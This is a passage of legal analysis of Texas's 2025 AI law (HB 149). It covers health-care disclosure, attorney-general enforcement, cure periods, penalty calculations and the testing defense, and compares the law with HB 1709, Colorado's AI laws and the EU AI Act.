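Health practitioners must also follow Senate Bill 1188, another 2025 law, in chapter 183 of the Texas Health and Safety Code. It lets them use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations, if they stay within the scope of their license and review AI-created records according to the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must tell their patients. A radiologist in private practice therefore has to disclose the use of a tumor-detection tool under SB 1188, even if subsection (f) turns out to cover only public providers.

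It is less clear that SB 1188 covers the clinic's note-drafting software, because writing down what a doctor said is not diagnosis. Sidley Austin describes the review rule as covering all AI-generated medical records, but the statute makes review a condition of diagnostic use. A doctor should check the draft anyway, since an invented allergy or dose could hurt someone. The law also restricts where electronic health records are physically kept, which Sidley Austin summarizes as a ban on offshoring them, so the clinic should ask where its software vendor stores the notes.

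### Agencies without funding

Section 9 of HB 149 excuses state agencies from unfunded duties, so an agency could rely on it to leave its chatbot unlabeled. The agency would then have to certify in its next budget request that it had not carried out the duty, and estimate what doing so would cost. That paperwork might take longer than adding a one-sentence label. The section also lets an agency use other available money to carry out the duty.

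The clause does not help the city or a private clinic, because neither is a state agency. It probably does not suspend the prohibitions either, since an agency needs no budget to refrain from social scoring.

### From complaint to lawsuit

If the clinic tells nobody about its software and a patient finds out, the patient cannot sue under the Act. Section 552.101 also bars anyone from basing a private claim under another law on a violation of the chapter. The patient can instead complain through an online mechanism that the attorney general must maintain.

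That complaint allows the attorney general to issue a civil investigative demand, a formal request for information before any lawsuit. The attorney general can use it to ask what the system is for, what data it was trained on, what its known limitations are and how the clinic monitors it. The House text would have required "a description" of several of these things. The final text requires only "a high-level description", though the attorney general can also request other documents reasonably necessary to the investigation. Cruz Melendez and colleagues note that the Act gives no power to investigate without a consumer's complaint. The attorney general can still enforce the Act against violations found while investigating under other state laws.

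If the attorney general concludes that the clinic violated the chapter, the attorney general sends it a written notice identifying the provisions involved. The state cannot sue before the 60th day after that notice. It cannot sue at all if the clinic cures the violation before then and sends a written statement that it has done so, has documented the cure and has changed its policies where necessary. The clinic could write to its past patients, add a sentence to its check-in script and send the attorney general copies of both, and it would then pay nothing. The House text would also have required the clinic to tell the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council and, where feasible, the patient who complained. The Senate removed both requirements, so the patient may never learn what happened.

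A company can easily add a missing disclosure within the sixty-day cure period, but fixing a faulty model can take longer. Norton Rose Fulbright observes that a company may have to change a system that someone else built, in which case a notice of violation could effectively require the company to stop using it.

If the clinic does nothing, only the attorney general can bring the case. The state can seek penalties, an injunction, attorney's fees and investigative costs. The clinic can ask for an expedited hearing if it believes in good faith that it complied. The attorney general cannot seek penalties over a system that nobody has deployed, even though several prohibitions also cover development.

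After a court finds a violation, the attorney general may recommend further action by the violator's licensing agency. That agency can impose probation, add a fine of up to $100,000, or suspend or revoke the license, which may matter more to a doctor than the fine.

A case against the city would be harder. The Act imposes penalties on "a person", and under Texas's general rules for reading statutes, that word does not normally waive a government's immunity from suit. In *City of Galveston v. State* (2007), the Texas Supreme Court held that a city was immune even from the state's own claim for damages. The attorney general might still get an injunction, but financial penalties for an unlabeled city chatbot look doubtful.

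### Calculating the penalty

The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the court considers curable or for breaking the written statement that ended an earlier case. The penalty for an uncurable violation is $80,000 to $200,000. A continued violation carries a penalty of $2,000 to $40,000 a day.

The Act does not specify whether the daily penalty replaces the basic penalty or is added to it. If it is added, the total for 30 days of a single curable violation would be between $70,000 and $1,212,000. The Act also does not specify whether the days are counted from the violation, the notice or the end of the cure period.

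The number of violations can matter even more. Suppose the clinic failed to inform 500 patients. The table leaves out any daily penalties.

| The court's finding | Counted as one violation | Counted as 500 violations |
|---|---|---|
| Curable | $10,000 to $12,000 | $5 million to $6 million |
| Uncurable | $80,000 to $200,000 | $40 million to $100 million |

The state has a good textual argument for counting 500 violations, because subsection (f) requires the provider to inform "the recipient" of each service. The clinic would reply that it made one mistake, leaving a sentence out of its check-in procedure. The minimum penalties give a judge a reason to count fewer violations. Counting 500 would require a penalty of at least $5 million, which would ruin many small practices and invite a challenge under the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

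The Act does not define "curable" either. Norton Rose Fulbright suggests that the word might refer to a violation's severity or to the time needed to fix it, and expects courts to decide. The Act makes more sense if a late notice counts as a cure. The state could argue that a missed notice is uncurable because the date of the appointment has passed, but that reading would make the cure period useless for almost every breach of the health-care duty.

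### Testing, internal review and reasonable care

Section 552.105(e)(2) protects defendants who discover a violation through feedback from other people, by following a state agency's guidelines, or through testing, including "red-team" testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. An internal review also counts, but only if the defendant substantially complies with a recognized framework for managing AI risks. The Act names the generative AI profile published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency, as one such framework. Adopting the profile is not a complete defense, because the defendant must also have found the violation through its review.

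The defense works well for the clinic. If the clinic discovers through its annual audit under the NIST profile that the front desk has stopped giving notices, it has a defense. Without that protection, it might avoid auditing. The defense suits the prohibitions less well because most of them depend on intent, and a company is unlikely to learn its own intent from a test, though it might discover that a rogue employee had built something for a prohibited purpose.

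Read literally, the defense is much too broad. Norton Rose Fulbright notes that the text sets no deadline for curing the violation. The text does not mention a cure at all, so a clinic could discover a violation, continue it and still claim protection. "Feedback" from any person who believes a violation has occurred might even include the attorney general's own notice, which would let every defendant claim the defense. A court would probably read it more narrowly, perhaps to cover only violations that the defendant found itself and then stopped.

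Subsection (c) adds a rebuttable presumption that a person "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", but no provision of chapter 552 requires reasonable care. The phrase is probably left over from HB 1709, which required reasonable care from companies with high-risk systems. A defendant may still cite the presumption, for instance to argue that a hospital gave an emergency patient notice as soon as reasonably possible. The presumption does not answer a charge of intentional discrimination, because a person can use reasonable care and still intend to discriminate.

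### The enforcement record

Section 8 of HB 149 gave the attorney general until 1 September 2026 to post the complaint mechanism. A June 2026 version of the Texas Attorney General's *Here's what you need to know before you file a complaint* directs complaints about AI systems to the office's privacy form and does not mention the Act. If that form is the required mechanism, the office posted it before the deadline. According to the page, complaints are open to the public, and a complaint number does not mean the office has opened a case.

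SB 1964, the 2025 law on government use of AI, also requires a complaint page. Counsel Stack's *Artificial Intelligence System Complaint Web Page* (2026) reproduces the provision, which lets any "person" report unlawful harm from an AI system and ask the Department of Information Resources for an explanation. A rejected job applicant, who is probably not a consumer under HB 149, could use that page. But only a complaint made through HB 149's own mechanism allows a demand under section 552.103, so using a single form for both laws could lead to disputes about which complaints allow one.

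As of May 2026, Sidley Austin knew of no enforcement action under the Act, and the state's most prominent AI case since then relies on other laws. The attorney general's office may still have acted without filing suit, since the Act does not require it to publish notices of violation and a company that cures a violation in time does not go to court.

The attorney general's office has long preferred the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), the state's general consumer protection law. In September 2024 it settled with Pieces Technology, which had supplied generative AI to several Texas hospitals, over allegations that the company had misled customers by advertising a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. In May 2026 Attorney General Ken Paxton brought DTPA suits against Netflix, Meta, WhatsApp and Discord within days of each other, according to Crowell & Moring's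 *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026).

On 23 October 2026 Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Collin County. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026), which summarizes the petition, lists one count under the DTPA, one under the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment Act, a children's online safety law, and none under chapter 552. Texas alleges that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe while it promoted self-harm, and that the company did not properly verify users' ages. The state wants a court to keep minors off ChatGPT and to require outside approval before OpenAI releases new models in Texas. OpenAI told Smalley (*Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, 2026) that it works with experts to reduce risks and favors rules for the whole industry.

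Texas has clear reasons to use the DTPA instead of the Act against OpenAI. Under section 552.052 of the Act, the state would have to prove that OpenAI intentionally aimed to encourage self-harm or violence. Under the DTPA, it can argue that the company misled people about a dangerous product, regardless of what the company intended. The DTPA also lacks the Act's 60-day cure period. Its maximum penalty of $10,000 per violation is far below the Act's $200,000, but with millions of users, the number of violations could matter more than the penalty for each.

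Politics may also affect which companies the state pursues. Paxton was running for the US Senate with money from Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI. Klibanoff (2026) reported in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Texas had taken no action against Musk over Grok's sexualized images. Because only the attorney general can enforce the Act, victims cannot sue under it if he declines to act.

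On 3 November 2026 voters elected Nathan Johnson, a state senator, as attorney general, and he will be the first Democrat to hold the office in almost 30 years (Klibanoff, 2026, *Nathan Johnson wins Texas attorney general's office in big upset*). Johnson was in the Senate when it passed HB 149 unanimously. He will inherit the OpenAI case in January 2027, and he could try to add claims under the Act after giving the company written notice and 60 days to cure the alleged violations.

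## The earlier high-risk draft, Colorado's law and the EU AI Act compared

HB 1709 would have regulated AI systems based on the decisions they influenced, regardless of intent. The bill borrowed heavily from Colorado's 2024 law and the EU AI Act, and governments have since postponed or replaced large parts of both laws.

### How HB 1709 worked

The main duties in HB 1709 applied to high-risk systems, meaning AI systems that were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Such decisions included those that materially affected a consumer's access to a job, a loan, housing, insurance, health care, schooling or parole. A system was a substantial factor only if the decision-maker considered it, it was likely to alter the outcome, and it weighed more heavily than any other factor. The last condition made the duties easy to avoid. An employer that gave an AI score 35% of the weight and an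 interview 40% would have been exempt from them, even if the score decided most close cases.

Developers had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", which meant an AI system discriminating in ways that other laws already prohibited. Before supplying a system, a developer had to give the deployer a report on its proper uses, known limitations, performance, training data and discrimination risks. A developer with reason to believe that a system broke the rules had to fix, disable or recall it.

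The draft also required deployers to use reasonable care. They had to complete an impact assessment, a written analysis of the system's purpose, data, performance, risks and safeguards, every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The text published by the Texas Legislature exempted a developer that used its own system and did not supply it to outside deployers. For example, a bank that built a credit model only for its own use would not have had to complete the assessment required of a bank that bought one.

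Developers and deployers both needed a risk management policy. If a system interacted with consumers, they had to disclose its purpose, the factors behind any decision, the roles of humans and machines, and the consumer's rights. A deployer that discovered algorithmic discrimination had to notify the people affected and a state body. Consumers could appeal a decision that harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and could demand an explanation. The bill did not specify who would hear the appeal or whether the deployer had to change anything.

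HB 1709 was already milder than Capriglione's October 2024 draft in most respects. The draft covered any system that was a "contributing factor", which could mean one consideration among many, and it required impact assessments twice a year. It also required trained people to oversee consequential decisions, banned emotion recognition without express consent, and let consumers sue over prohibited uses, though only for court orders and legal costs. HB 1709 dropped all of these but raised the lowest fines tenfold, from $5,000–$10,000 to $50,000–$100,000.

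The small-business exemption in both versions would have covered many firms that most people would not consider small, because the federal size limits vary by industry and reach 1,500 employees in some.

### Four laws side by side

The duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination came from Colorado's SB 24-205. The right to an explanation closely follows Article 86 of the EU AI Act. The table gives Colorado's law as the legislature passed it in 2024. The European column describes the rules for high-risk systems, except where noted.

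| | HB 1709 | The Act | Colorado SB 24-205 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI is the weightiest factor in a consequential decision | A prohibited use, or certain government and health-care uses | AI makes, or is a substantial factor in, a consequential decision | A listed use, such as hiring, or a safety role in a regulated product |
| Persons bound | Developers, distributors and deployers, except small businesses | Any person under some bans; public bodies and health-care providers under other provisions | Developers and deployers, with fewer duties for some small deployers | Providers (roughly, developers), deployers, importers and distributors |
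| Duties before use | Reasonable care, developer's report, risk policy; impact assessments annually | None for most private companies | Reasonable care, developer's documentation, risk program, impact assessment | Risk management, data checks, documentation, human oversight, conformity assessment |
| Notice to individuals | Detailed notice when a system interacts with them | From government agencies and health-care providers | Before the decision, with reasons after an adverse one | When a listed system makes or assists decisions about them |
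| Appeal | Yes, with no procedure | None | Human review where technically feasible | A right to an explanation, but no appeal |
| Role of intent | None in the high-risk duties | Central to most prohibitions | None | None |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | National authorities, and the EU's AI Office for some systems |
| Cure period | 30 days | 60 days | No fixed period | No fixed period |
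| Maximum penalty | $200,000 per violation, or $40,000 a day for continuing ones | The same | Generally $20,000 per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices |

Colorado's law had a defense for companies that both discovered and cured a violation through feedback, testing or internal review, if they also followed a recognized risk framework. The Act's defense for violations found through testing appears to descend from it. Texas omitted the requirement to cure, which explains why its version is so broad.

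### Where Colorado and Europe stand in December 2026

Colorado's 2024 law never took effect. Legislators had already postponed it from February to 30 June 2026 when Elon Musk's xAI challenged it in federal court. The Justice Department intervened, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) called a "lighter-touch" regime.

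The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers automated technology that "materially influences" decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, it drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. The remaining duties are mostly to provide information, keep records and offer a chance to have a person reconsider the decision.

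Some details were still undecided in the autumn. The statute requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January, and the Colorado Attorney General's Office's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing for 26 October. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay the start date.

The EU AI Act is partly in force, but its high-risk rules are not. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. Standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's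 *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

The same regulation added bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider violates them by releasing a system intended for that purpose, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards when such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible. This standard falls between HB 1709's ban on any system "capable of" producing unlawful images and the Act's "sole intent" test. It would give a regulator a far better case against a general image generator such as Grok than Texas has.

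### One hiring tool under each law

Suppose an employer with 2,000 workers buys a résumé-screening tool. The tool sends 60% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants to interviews and automatically rejects the rest. Nobody finds evidence that the employer or the vendor intended this result.

Under HB 1709, the vendor would have had to report known discrimination risks, and the employer would have needed a risk policy and an annual impact assessment. That assessment had to address discrimination, so it would probably have exposed the gap if the employer had data on applicants' sex. After a complaint, the attorney general could have demanded the assessment. The employer would have had 30 days to cure any violation before facing a fine of $50,000 to $100,000.

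However, HB 1709 might not have covered the tool. Its list of consequential decisions included employment, but only decisions about a "consumer" counted, and the bill defined that term to exclude anyone acting in an employment context. A court would probably have tried to give the word "employment" in the list some effect. The October 2024 draft avoided the problem by defining "consumer" more broadly.

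The Act requires nothing of this employer before it uses the tool. A rejected woman is probably not a consumer, so she probably cannot file the complaint that allows the attorney general to demand information. Even if the attorney general obtained the pass rates, they would not by themselves prove intent to discriminate, so the state would lose on these facts.

If the employer had been in Denver, SB 24-205 would have required it to use reasonable care, run a risk program, complete an impact assessment and notify applicants. It would have had to give rejected applicants reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, where feasible, human review. If it discovered algorithmic discrimination, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

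From January 2027 that employer will instead have to announce its use of the tool in advance and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, describe the tool's role in plain language. The rejected applicant can ask which data the tool used, correct errors and request human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". SB 26-189 expressly counts job applicants as consumers, so it avoids the flaw in HB 1709. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* notes that the draft rules also cover who is qualified to conduct the review. The 60/30 gap would not by itself violate SB 26-189, but Colorado's existing discrimination laws would still apply, and courts would divide fault between the employer and the vendor.

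In the EU, the high-risk rules will require the vendor to check its training data for bias, document the system, design it for human oversight and assess its conformity before sale. These duties will also apply to vendors based outside the EU, according to the text marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). The employer will have to assign a competent person to oversee the tool, monitor it, and inform applicants and its workers' representatives. A private employer generally will not need the separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights. After a complaint, regulators could inspect the documentation, order changes or withdraw the tool from the market. Most of these duties will not apply to a tool first sold before December 2027 unless its design changes significantly. The EU's older equality laws already prohibit unjustified indirect discrimination.

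Federal employment law protects the rejected women in Texas more than the Act does. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employers with at least 15 workers, prohibits hiring practices that have an unjustified disparate impact, whatever the motive. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of disparate impact. Here the ratio is 30/60, or one half.

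The number of applicants also matters. With 200 men and 200 women, the gap is about six standard deviations, and chance is not a plausible explanation. With ten of each, the gap is less than one and a half standard deviations, and the case would be weak.

If the women prove a disparate impact, the employer must show that the tool is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the women can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. They can seek back pay and a court order, but punitive damages require proof of intent. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, but applicants can still sue. The Texas Labor Code contains a similar rule.

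These claims are hard to bring in practice because a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, not the pass rates, and may not know that software made the decision. The employer may never have calculated the rates. HB 1709 would have helped most with this problem because it required both a notice and an assessment.

### What survived from HB 1709

Section 552.103 lists what the attorney general may ask about after a complaint, and it repeats much of the old impact assessment. Both lists include the system's purpose, inputs, outputs, performance metrics, known limitations and monitoring. The Texas Legislature left out an analysis of discrimination risks, the item that mattered most to the hiring example. The attorney general can request "any metrics the person uses" and "any known limitations", so a company that never tested its tool has little to hand over. The final item covers other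 relevant documents, but only those that already exist.

Two of the Texas Act's bans come from Article 5 of the EU AI Act. HB 1709 copied the EU ban on manipulative techniques almost word for word, and the Texas Act replaced it with a narrower ban on incitement. HB 1709 also banned social scoring even when it had no bad consequence, which made it stricter than the EU rule. The Texas Act requires any one of three consequences. The two about unfavorable treatment come from the EU rule, and Texas added the infringement of a legal right. The Texas Act's wording on social scoring is therefore closer to the EU's than HB 1709's was, but the EU ban also covers private companies.

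The lowest range of fines fell from $50,000–$100,000 to $10,000–$12,000, which is still above the October 2024 figure. The top fines stayed the same, and the cure period doubled.

The Act overrides local rules on the use of any AI system, while HB 1709 would have overridden only those on *high-risk* systems. The Act therefore takes more power from Texas cities, even though it puts less state regulation in place of local rules.

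### Why Capriglione rewrote the bill

By early 2025, bills of this kind had powerful opponents. In February Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, warned that they were bringing the EU AI Act to America. In January OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a huge data-center project whose first site was in Abilene, Texas, and the state had an obvious interest in looking friendly to the industry. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a similar bill ten days after Capriglione filed HB 149. It had become hard to win Republican support for a bill modeled on Colorado's, though none of this proves which argument persuaded Capriglione.

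Critics objected first to the cost of compliance. General-purpose chatbots can sort résumés or summarize loan files, so a duty tied to hiring or lending decisions can fall on any company whose staff use one for that work. The company then needs policies, assessments and probably lawyers, even if its use is harmless. The burden would be greatest for smaller firms that are too large for the exemption, and some might avoid useful tools that are fairer than the people they replace.

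The other objection was that Colorado's law regulated the results of AI use regardless of intent. Polis told legislators this was one of his reservations when he signed the law in May 2024, and wrote that discrimination laws generally focus on intentional conduct. That is too simple, since Title VII and the Fair Housing Act have long covered unintended effects, but Texas adopted a similar position a year later.

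The case for preventive duties is that harm from these systems is easy to miss and hard to undo. Recital 57 of the EU AI Act warns that hiring systems may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination, including against women, and may affect people's careers and livelihoods. A vendor can sell the same biased model to hundreds of employers, which spreads the bias much further than a single manager could. Lawsuits usually come after the harm is done, and only from people who suspect they were treated unfairly.

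The hiring example supports this second case, though it does not justify HB 1709. A bill that exempted tools built in-house, and perhaps hiring altogether, would have imposed much of the cost critics feared while missing some of the worst risks. A short duty to measure pass rates, keep the results and tell applicants about the tool would have addressed most of the problem with much less paperwork.

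### Federal pressure on state AI laws

When Governor Abbott signed the Act in June 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI. The Senate removed it from a budget bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December 2025, three weeks before the Act took effect, President Trump signed an executive order that also sought to limit state AI laws.

The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws could also lose some federal broadband money. Texas had the largest allocation, about $3.3 billion, but only funds left over after building networks were at risk. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the Act remains enforceable unless Congress or a court overrides it.

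Federal pressure has had its clearest result so far in Colorado. The order criticized the state's 2024 law by name, arguing that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. By mid-May 2026, the Justice Department had joined xAI's case and the state had replaced the law. Colorado's businesses and governor had wanted changes from the start, so federal pressure was not the only cause.

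The Act's design protects it considerably against this kind of attack, because it does not require any company to adjust a model's results to reduce a disparity, and disparate impact alone cannot prove a violation. The order also called for a proposed federal law that would leave in place state rules on child safety and on government's own use of AI. Those exceptions would probably protect the ban on chatbots that imitate children, the social-scoring ban and the notices that agencies owe. The notice from private health-care providers is more exposed, because the order targets disclosures that violate the First Amendment, though a short factual statement to patients is among the easiest kinds of compelled speech to defend.

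A broad moratorium passed by Congress would be a greater threat to the Act, which regulates AI specifically and might be blocked even though its requirements are mild. The version the House passed in 2025 exempted general laws that treated AI like any other technology. Under a similar rule, Texas could lose much of the Act but keep the DTPA, which it is already using against OpenAI.
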